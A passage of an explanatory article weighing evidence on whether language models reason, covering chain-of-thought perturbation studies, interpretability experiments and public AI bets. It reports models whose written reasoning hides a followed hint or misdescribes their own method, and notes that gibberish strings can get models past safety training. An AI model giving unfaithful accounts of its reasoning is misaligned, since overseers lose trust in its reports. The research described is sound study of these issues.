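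| Training mazes | Search records in training | Correct paths, same type | Correct paths, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary mazes | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mazes | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on irrelevant records never wrote a valid record, but they usually found more paths than the models trained on correct records. In another experiment, accuracy dropped when only some of the records were irrelevant and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent format helps the model more than a meaningful one.

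This striking result shows that a model can learn during training to benefit from irrelevant text, but it does not show whether a model trained on relevant text ignores what the text means. To find that out, an experimenter has to alter the text after the model has written it.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) show in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* how meaningless text can help a transformer. The transformer performs computations at every position in the text, and later positions can use the results, so extra tokens allow more computation whatever the tokens are.

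Pfau and colleagues trained models with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right every time.

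The model learned to use the dots only with special training, in which half of the examples contained written sums of pairs that the network could compute in parallel. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. Training on steps that built on one another also didn't help in eight of nine runs. Commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions. However, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models now carry out several hidden steps over such filler, and that these steps can be recovered from the models' internal activity.

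When a model writes dots instead of reasoning steps, readers can't tell from the text how it reached its answer. But the dots don't support the claim that models only retrieve answers, because a network that adds pairs of numbers without writing out the sums is calculating.

### What approximate retrieval predicts

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Kambhampati reasoned that unfamiliar names should disrupt retrieval but not planning, so his group tested models on block puzzles with the names disguised. The model o1-preview solved about half of them.

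Kambhampati and colleagues have since proposed, as a speculation, that a chain of thought works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

P(correct answer given *T* and *A*) > P(correct answer given *T* alone).

Training teaches the model to write suitable intermediate text before its answer. This text might help by making the problem more like the training examples, and it need not mean anything to a reader. Strings of gibberish can also change a model's behavior, for example by getting it past its safety training.

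The inequality alone isn't enough to decide between skeptics and proponents, because it also holds when *A* is a sound derivation. They disagree about whether *A* works by making the problem more familiar, and that claim leads to different predictions.

| Situation | If the text aids retrieval | If the text carries reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text from other problems | Can help as much as relevant text | Should help less |
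| Length of the text | Depends on how familiar the problem is | Grows with the steps required |
| One intermediate value changed | Answer stays the same or changes unpredictably | Answer changes to the one that now follows, unless the model catches the error |
| Long random problems with simple steps | Accuracy falls once possible problems far outnumber the examples | Accuracy holds up as long as each step is reliable |

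The maze results favor retrieval on the first two rows. On familiar mazes, the length of the model's text closely tracked the length of the A* search (a rank correlation of 0.98). On grids with random walls, which that model had not trained on, the correlation was 0.02. A model trained on complex mazes also failed on grids without walls, often after writing an extremely long search record.

These models are tiny and were trained only on mazes, so they may differ from commercial models. Kambhampati's group has partly answered this objection. It further trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes and found largely the same pattern. Llama and Qwen models also answered questions more accurately after training on incorrect steps than on correct ones. But these models are still small, and they learned from text the researchers chose rather than learning to write their own.

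### Steps that seem to do nothing

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much the steps a reasoning model writes affect its answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, then asked the model for its final answer straight away. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average of the two effects. If the change lowers the probability from 90% to 60% in the first case and from 30% to 20% in the second, the score is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.20.

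In this analysis, a step counts as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

The second result shows that some steps matter, and the measured share of idle steps may be too high. The model has to answer immediately after the step being tested, so the score misses any effect that passes through later steps. For example, the first sum in a ten-step calculation may score close to zero because the model can't yet guess the answer. Deleting that sum from a finished chain also does little harm, since later steps already contain its result.

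Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence of padding. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened reasoning chains, and it then wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but by these figures it is 33%.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided the problem with immediate answers by changing one step in a chain that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. On grade-school word problems, changing a number or an operation led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder arithmetic with many operations, the rate was 64.5%. The model apparently relied on its written steps only when a problem was too hard to solve without them.

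A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, went wrong in only 3% to 17% of cases when its written reasoning contained a false step, depending on the test collection. This result is ambiguous, because a model can avoid being misled either by ignoring the text or by checking it. Jia and Mu used another model to classify which had happened, but the share of continuations it labeled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. Two people who labeled a sample of 500 agreed 97% of the time and found less self-correction than the classifying model had.

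### A task that can't be done without the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each pass through it allows only a fixed number of operations in a row, however long the input is. To do more, the model has to write something down and read it back. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best possible accuracy in a fixed number of passes. In its hardest task, an object has 60 possible orientations, and the model has to track its orientation through a list of random rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't just total them. For long enough lists, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

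He and colleagues trained small models to write down the orientation after every rotation. These models were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations also did no better than chance. Among models that wrote nothing, those with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

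On this task the model needs the content of the steps, and it can't recall whole answers from memory. Even with only eight rotations, there are about 170 trillion possible lists. But a single step needs only a table of 60 × 60, or 3,600, entries. Retrieval is an alternative to reasoning only if the model retrieves more than a single step. A model that recalls the right entry each time and carries the result forward is following a procedure, as a child does when using memorized times tables for long multiplication.

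The researchers also gave existing reasoning models the task in words. Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, but no model exceeded 3% when filler replaced its written steps. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because the models did just as badly on a version that a single pass could solve in principle. The result shows that Qwen relied on its steps, but another network might not need to.

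The same model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME contest fell by 82 percentage points when its written reasoning was erased. When the first quarter of the text was kept, the model got 13% of the problems right, and that text already stated the answer for 16% of them. With half the text, the figures were 33% and 38%, and with three-quarters, they were 60% and 68%. This is good evidence that the model did not choose its answer at the start and justify it afterward.

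Some comparisons of this kind are unreliable. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without. But without steps it also scored 3% at judging whether a text was positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%, so something besides the missing steps must have gone wrong.

An answer can also depend on text that a reader would misunderstand. The proofs by He and colleagues require the steps to carry information forward, but not in a form that people can read. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that the meaning isn't specific to one model. When weaker models received part of a stronger model's chain of thought, sometimes only the first 20%, they solved problems they had previously failed.

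### Commitments and hidden text

Kambhampati and colleagues ask for evidence "beyond circumstantial" that the written steps correspond to internal computation, but they don't name an experiment that would provide it. They also allow that some steps may have a readable meaning by coincidence, so examples of sound steps can't refute their position. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Bubeck didn't name a result about these steps that would change his mind, and the two sides have not agreed on one.

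The third row of the table of predictions could supply a test. An experimenter would change one intermediate value, delete the rest of the text, and calculate in advance which answer now follows. If the model usually gives that answer or points out the changed value, it is using the written steps to reach its answer, as it appears to. If it usually keeps the old answer without comment or gives an unrelated one, it isn't using them that way. Jia and Mu came close to this test, finding that incorrect continuations reused more of the inserted material. The problems would have to be too hard for the model to solve without writing.

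Outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show their models' raw reasoning text. Summaries are a poor substitute. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint. The visible answer failed to acknowledge the hint in more than half of them, but the raw text and the answer both failed to in only 11.8%. Readers may also find summaries too persuasive. Kambhampati's group found that people who saw a model's working, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. A company could still run the test on its own models, using problems that both sides chose and predictions that both published beforehand.

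## Evidence from inside the network

A model's written steps can misrepresent how it reached an answer, so some researchers examine the computation itself. Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number the network produces, change some of those numbers, and let the network finish computing its answer. Working out what the numbers represent is harder.

### Reading a network and editing it

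As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space, and they call these directions features. The further the point lies in such a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A network seems to have more features than neurons, so one neuron usually contributes to many features, and researchers often train a second network to separate them.

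*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic tested a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when the model read about the bridge in various languages or received a picture of it. A feature for bridges in general would also have become active, so the team checked that only this bridge produced the strongest activity. They then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

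Without that last step, it would be unclear whether the feature affected anything Claude wrote. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a feature with no such effect to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that make Claude more likely to say a particular word later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" pattern was present in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it, and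 a researcher could not have told which from the activations alone.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also have memorized the ending from similar sentences.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that promotes naming a capital city. Together, the Texas features and this group promoted the answer "Austin".

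That diagram described the approximation, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups of features and their labels, then tested the hypothesis by suppressing one group at a time in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital, and Claude answered with capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

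The researchers then gave Claude the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still said Dallas. If Claude had only memorized "Austin" as the ending of that sentence, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

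The diagram also contained a direct, memorized path from Dallas to Austin, which supported the same answer as the two-step path. People on both sides often ask whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it, and in this case it did some of each.

Gurnee and colleagues tried 50 two-step questions on newer models, which gives a better idea of how common such steps are than one well-chosen example. One question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appears partway through the network, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When they chose replacements at random from the same category, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

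The pattern for "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", in which case replacing the animal would also have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also replaced the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two changes worked. Replacing the animal took effect about 17% earlier, before the model had computed the number of legs.

They also made the same replacement, China for France, in other questions about France, and Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacements. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present. The model may have found those answers in another way, or the method may not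 have captured the concept properly.

If models only recalled complete answers, the predicted change would almost never happen, so a rate of 70% is strong evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models approximately retrieve single facts. Claude has surely read that spiders spin webs and that they have eight legs, so a skeptic can describe the whole process as two retrievals in a row. But linking retrievals this way is already a short procedure, as it was in the task of tracking an object's rotations.

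### Components that work with variables

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus argued that human thought requires operations over variables. A variable is a placeholder, like *x* in the instruction "copy *x*", and an operation over a variable works for any value. His networks that copied even numbers but turned 1111 into 1110 had no such operation. In 1999, he and his colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on made-up syllables in the patterns ABA and ABB, and concluded that infants can learn rules of this kind.

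*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same two patterns. Each problem had two complete examples and a third that lacked its last word. The words were random, so the model couldn't get the answer from associations between them. It was right 95% of the time.

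The team, which included Taylor Webb from the letter-string dispute, then looked for the components responsible. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and found three kinds that act in turn:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, connect the last word of a complete example to the matching word before it. They pass on where the match was, in first or second place, and little about which word it was.
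2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, collect these places from the complete examples and predict which place the missing word should come from.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the word that occupies that place in the incomplete example and promote it as the answer.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues recorded a head's output on one problem and inserted it while the model worked on another, a technique called patching. This invented pair, with one complete example instead of two, shows how they chose the problems.

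| Problem | Complete example | Incomplete example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp | cloud spoon | cloud |
| ABB | river lamp lamp | spoon cloud | cloud |
| ABA, with head output from ABB | lamp river lamp | cloud spoon | spoon (predicted) |

The right answer to both original problems is "cloud". If the head's output stands for "second place", inserting it into the first problem should push the model toward "spoon". Copying the word "cloud" from one problem to the other can't have that effect.

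The model gives every possible next word a raw score, and Yang and colleagues calculated

*s* = (spoon − cloud, after patching) − (spoon − cloud, before patching).

If "spoon" trails "cloud" by 7 points before the change and leads by 3 afterward, *s* is 10. Heads with high *s* values appeared at the words and in the layer order that the account predicted. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same drop.

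Ordinary induction heads do simple pattern matching. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads (scores for the two behaviors have a correlation of only 0.13), so the model was not just repeating sequences of words.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the results contradict a claim they attribute to Marcus and others, that networks need built-in machinery for symbols. They also say the results support the older claim that abstract thought requires some kind of symbols. So a skeptic who followed Marcus in 2001 was right about what the task requires, but wrong if they thought a network couldn't learn it. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contains traces of the particular words.

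It does help that transformers compare words with one another and use separate numbers for finding a word and for passing on its content. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, removed such parts from small networks, then trained the networks from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB. In their main test, they replaced the internal representation of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. It always switched, both in a standard transformer and in a plain network with no attention, which is much closer to the kind Marcus criticized.

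The variety of the training data made more difference. Transformers trained on 100 different tokens solved new problems but switched only 5% of the time, while those trained on 500 or more switched nearly every time. An ordinary test would have given both groups high scores, although only one had the mechanism. In a harder test that did separate them, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, then swapped the roles. The networks failed with 100 tokens, but with 10,000 even the plain network was always right. This comes close to Marcus's own test, because the swap puts familiar tokens where the network has never seen them.

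Repeating the first or second word is one of the simplest operations over a variable. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the first of the three kinds of head. The two studies show that networks can learn such operations and that Llama 3 uses one, but they don't show that models use these operations to write proofs or solve puzzles.

### Sums without carrying and directions without a map

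A network can also get right answers in ways that look much less like a textbook procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the standard method of carrying the 1.

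In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that smaller open models do arithmetic in a messier way. Many neurons each responded to a different pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made the answers that fit it more likely. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics, because none of the neurons carried out an algorithm and the models hadn't memorized the sums.

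A model can combine partial methods to get a correct answer, as it does for 36 + 59, but this may not work for longer problems. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to narrow the sum to a range of ten, while carrying works the same way at any length. So anyone who requires a procedure that works for new cases has reason to care which method a model uses, even when every answer is right.

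Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can predict well without a coherent inner model of its subject. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their directions contained impossible streets, including some that would have had to pass over others. When the researchers forced detours, models trained on efficient routes often got lost. Models trained on random routes did much better, which fits Li and Webb's finding about variety. Vafa's team could also usually read off the taxi's current intersection from inside the networks, which shows that a model can keep track of its position without having a coherent map.

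These were small models trained only on directions. Large models don't always handle numbers in parallel fragments. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Inside the network, 21 became prominent first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. Patching confirmed that the model used these values at those depths. The same family of models seems to add two numbers by combining partial methods and still work through a longer calculation in the right order.

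### When people match patterns as well

Skeptics often treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. To test whether people are also sensitive to such details, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 433 everyday questions to 46 language models and divided the same questions among 142 people. In one question, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent has to decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove.

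People chose the intended answers 71% of the time, and irrelevant details strongly affected their choices. When coffee was on the table, 79% said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so of stew. The models tended to go wrong on the same questions. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, resembled people most closely. Its results correlated with theirs at 0.89 across question types, though it got only 61% right.

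To find out what produced the resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan altered each question in two ways. Changing "North" to "South" in "The painting is North of Ali" changes the right answer, while changing the painting to a mountain does not. They estimated how much each attention head's response to either kind of change affected the model's answer, and identified the heads most sensitive to the abstract relation and those most sensitive to the content. Switching off a few content-sensitive heads quickly reduced Gemma's resemblance to people. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads did less harm than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they examined.

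Part of this result is unsurprising because the right answer is the same for coffee and stew, so only the content can explain why people do better on one than on the other. Heads that respond to content are the most likely to reproduce that difference. The result is therefore better evidence about why models share people's errors than about how they answer correctly. Some of the errors may also be sensible readings of an odd question. Someone who mentions turning on the stove usually means that the stew will be heated, and when over 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, the question is probably at fault. The researchers could also switch off parts of the models but not parts of people, so their subtitle's claim that the two share mechanisms is an inference from similar behavior.

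Even so, the study weakens the common argument that a model isn't reasoning if a change of content alters its answer. By that test, the people in the study weren't reasoning either. A skeptic could consistently accept that conclusion and keep the word "reasoning" for what people do when they stop and work something out, often on paper. But the skeptic could then no longer use ordinary human thought as the standard that models fail to meet, and would have to compare a model given time to write out its steps with a person given time to work on paper.

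The result is also a problem for proponents, because a model can resemble people by sharing their shortcuts. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, resembled people less. Evidence that a model reasons like a human, as Sébastien Bubeck claimed of OpenAI's, may therefore not show that it reasons well. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internals of these two models because they used them only through outside services. But DeepSeek has published R1's parameters, so a team with enough hardware could check whether a more accurate model relies more on its abstract heads.

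### A checklist for inner steps

Beckmann and Queloz want to ask about particular mechanisms instead of whether models understand. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has features that work like concepts. At the second, it connects them into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the third, it replaces many memorized facts with a compact mechanism that covers them all. Small networks sometimes make this last change suddenly, after a long period of memorizing examples. They begin to solve new ones, and their internal workings usually become simpler.

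Beckmann and Queloz point out that understanding and reasoning are different, but the tests they describe for a concept can also serve as a checklist for an intermediate step. The table applies these tests to two of the cases above.

| Test | Texas, in the Dallas question | First or second place, in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive:** is the representation active whenever the concept applies, however it is expressed? | Probably, judging by the texts that activate it | Largely: different words in the same role produce similar activity |
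| **Specific:** is it most active only then? | Uncertain, because the labels are rough | Partly: traces of the particular word remain |
| **Causal:** does changing it change the answer as predicted? | Yes, to Sacramento | Yes, toward the other word |
| **Used:** does its role explain why the model succeeds? | Partly, since a direct shortcut also helps | Yes: without the heads, the right answer's probability falls to zero |

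A system that looked up complete answers, such as Ned Block's machine with its stored conversations, would fail the third test because it has no intermediate step to change. But in a database that links a table of cities and states to a table of states and capitals, the entry for Texas would pass all four tests. So would the digit that a pocket calculator carries. The checklist can show that a system goes through a particular step, but people who don't think a calculator reasons will want something more, such as a mechanism for the choice between approaches that Goedecke requires.

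Researchers don't agree on what that extra mechanism would be. Yang and colleagues emphasize variables, Beckmann and Queloz emphasize compact principles, and Gurnee and colleagues emphasize a small set of representations that the model can report, call up on request and use for many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active of these representations at every point in the text, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, but the model could still do most ordinary text prediction. Studdiford and Lupyan think everyday reasoning is mostly pattern matching, in which case finding more pattern matching in a model would not count against it.

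### How much of a model researchers can see

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. In 2025 it took a person a few hours to understand what their method revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words. The newer method that Gurnee and colleagues used mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token. In one outside check, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, reproduced some of their findings on an open-weight model.

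Outsiders can do this work only on open-weight models. For the leading commercial models, they depend on what the developers choose to investigate and publish. The studies also cover only what happens while a network produces a word or two, whereas reasoning models do much of their work over thousands of written tokens. When researchers removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's most active internal representations, it lost much less accuracy on grade-school word problems if it could write out its steps. None of these studies traces how a model finds a long proof, the achievement proponents most often cite.

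### Naming the mechanism beforehand

Marcus came close to committing himself in advance in 2001, when he said that human thought requires operations over variables. But he did not say that any system with such operations reasons. He can also count finding them in a network as support for his theory, much as he called GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes on the ARC games a vindication. Such a finding can therefore show that networks can learn to use variables, but it can't settle whether Marcus should call what they do reasoning.

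Consciousness research offers a better model. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others published two criteria for a conscious machine. It must make selected information available for flexible use throughout the system, and it must monitor itself. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) applied these criteria to Claude. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache judged that it met the first and showed preliminary signs of the second. They also specified what evidence was missing: as an input becomes clearer, its representation should switch on abruptly instead of growing steadily. Anthropic added an experiment that blended two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers the activity followed the blend smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it jumped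 to one country or the other.

A skeptic of machine reasoning could make a similar commitment about experiments that replace a model's unspoken steps. Skeptics who think the model recalls complete answers should expect the predicted change to occur almost never, and the 70% rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 already counts heavily against that view. Skeptics who think the model retrieves each step separately can accept the 70% rate, but they would then have to name a result inside a network that they would not expect.

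## Bets and forecasts with written terms

People who bet on AI, unlike those who only argue about it, must agree on a criterion, a deadline and a judge before they know the result. This makes a bet the clearest kind of advance commitment. Most recorded bets are about what AI will achieve, and their relevance to reasoning depends on what the bettors thought the achievement would show.

### Bets on conversation, medals, pictures and exams

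In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is still open, and the $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen charity. Under the rules, three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with each of four candidates, a computer and three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must at least equal that of two of the three people. It faces six hours of questions in total, while interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study had five minutes. Even this longer test mainly measures how humanlike the computer seems.

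In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of being able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%. Models reached that standard in July 2025, a result with a Bayes factor of at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, although both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would move him toward Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, but less so if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem. The 2025 models failed that problem. A year later several systems earned perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

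In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a picture correctly within three years. Critics said that such programs associated words with images but didn't grasp how the words related to one another. Alexander wrote five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, holding a key in its mouth. To win, he needed a program to get at least three of the five scenes exactly right, with ten tries at each. After three months he announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. But he had asked for robots instead of people, because Imagen would not draw people, and readers disputed some of the pictures. He withdrew the claim, then declared victory again in 2025 with a newer model. An independent judge would probably have prevented the premature claim.

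In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the first exam that March. Caplan changed his mind, writing that enthusiasts had cried wolf about AI for decades but that GPT-4 was the wolf. But exam grades measure only correct answers, so a skeptic could accept the grades and still suspect that GPT-4 had pieced its answers together from economics textbooks.

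### A mathematician concedes early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was arguing online that people exaggerated what AI could do. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* gives the terms. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write a paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and Besiroglu would pay $250 if it couldn't. The paper had to be in number theory, and the AI had to produce it on its own. Litt would judge whether it was as good as the papers the journal published in 2025. Besiroglu's version of the terms, reproduced in *2025 in AI predictions*, also caps computing costs at $100,000 per paper.

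Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced ten significant results on open problems. He said AI had not yet met the criterion but that he expected it to very soon.

We learn more about reasoning from Litt's explanation than from his concession. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true". The models' best work covers what he calls a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. They still lack many of the skills that people use for such work, but they make up for this by far exceeding people in other respects. Litt had expected his criterion to require broad mathematical ability, much as Hofstadter once did with chess. When he found that a narrower ability would be enough, he paid up and said which assumption had been wrong.

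### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, sets out the broadest of the bets. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expected rapid progress, and Gary Marcus did not. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

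A panel of judges acceptable to both men will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. The tasks come from Marcus's earlier lists, excluding those that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree. Each task should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges are to consider whether a task is feasible, so that AI doesn't fail it merely because no company saw a reason to try it.

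Marcus and Brundage later amended two tasks. They specified that the obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The task on mathematical proofs originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check. Litt objected to that wording and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task. Under the new terms, the AI has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can connect to those libraries by reading no more than *N* further pages, where *N* is still "TBA".

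The ratings below are estimates from public evidence, not rulings by the panel.

| Task | Late 2026 | What only the judges can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an unseen movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Within reach | How to test a sense of humor |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | How many errors "reliably" allows |
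| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Within reach | Whether the quality matches the *New York Times* |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably met | Which games "almost any" covers |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Within reach | Whether the arguments are "cogent" |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain | How to establish that there are no bugs |
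| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Not met | The quality, and how much help is too much |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not met | The same |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed | The same, and whether mathematics counts |
| 10. Convert written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close | The value of *N*, and what counts as the same proof |

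At the end of 2025 the count was much lower. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and maybe none had solved any. *2025 in AI predictions* also said that no system had solved more than four, but that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

The evidence that AI can do the video-game task has become much stronger since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its own earlier reasoning. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that in June a newer Claude model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. AI agents have done less well at the card game *Slay the Spire*. Even with software built for that game, they won six of ten runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21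 at a setting two levels higher. But the task requires only the basics of a game, which those agents had presumably mastered.

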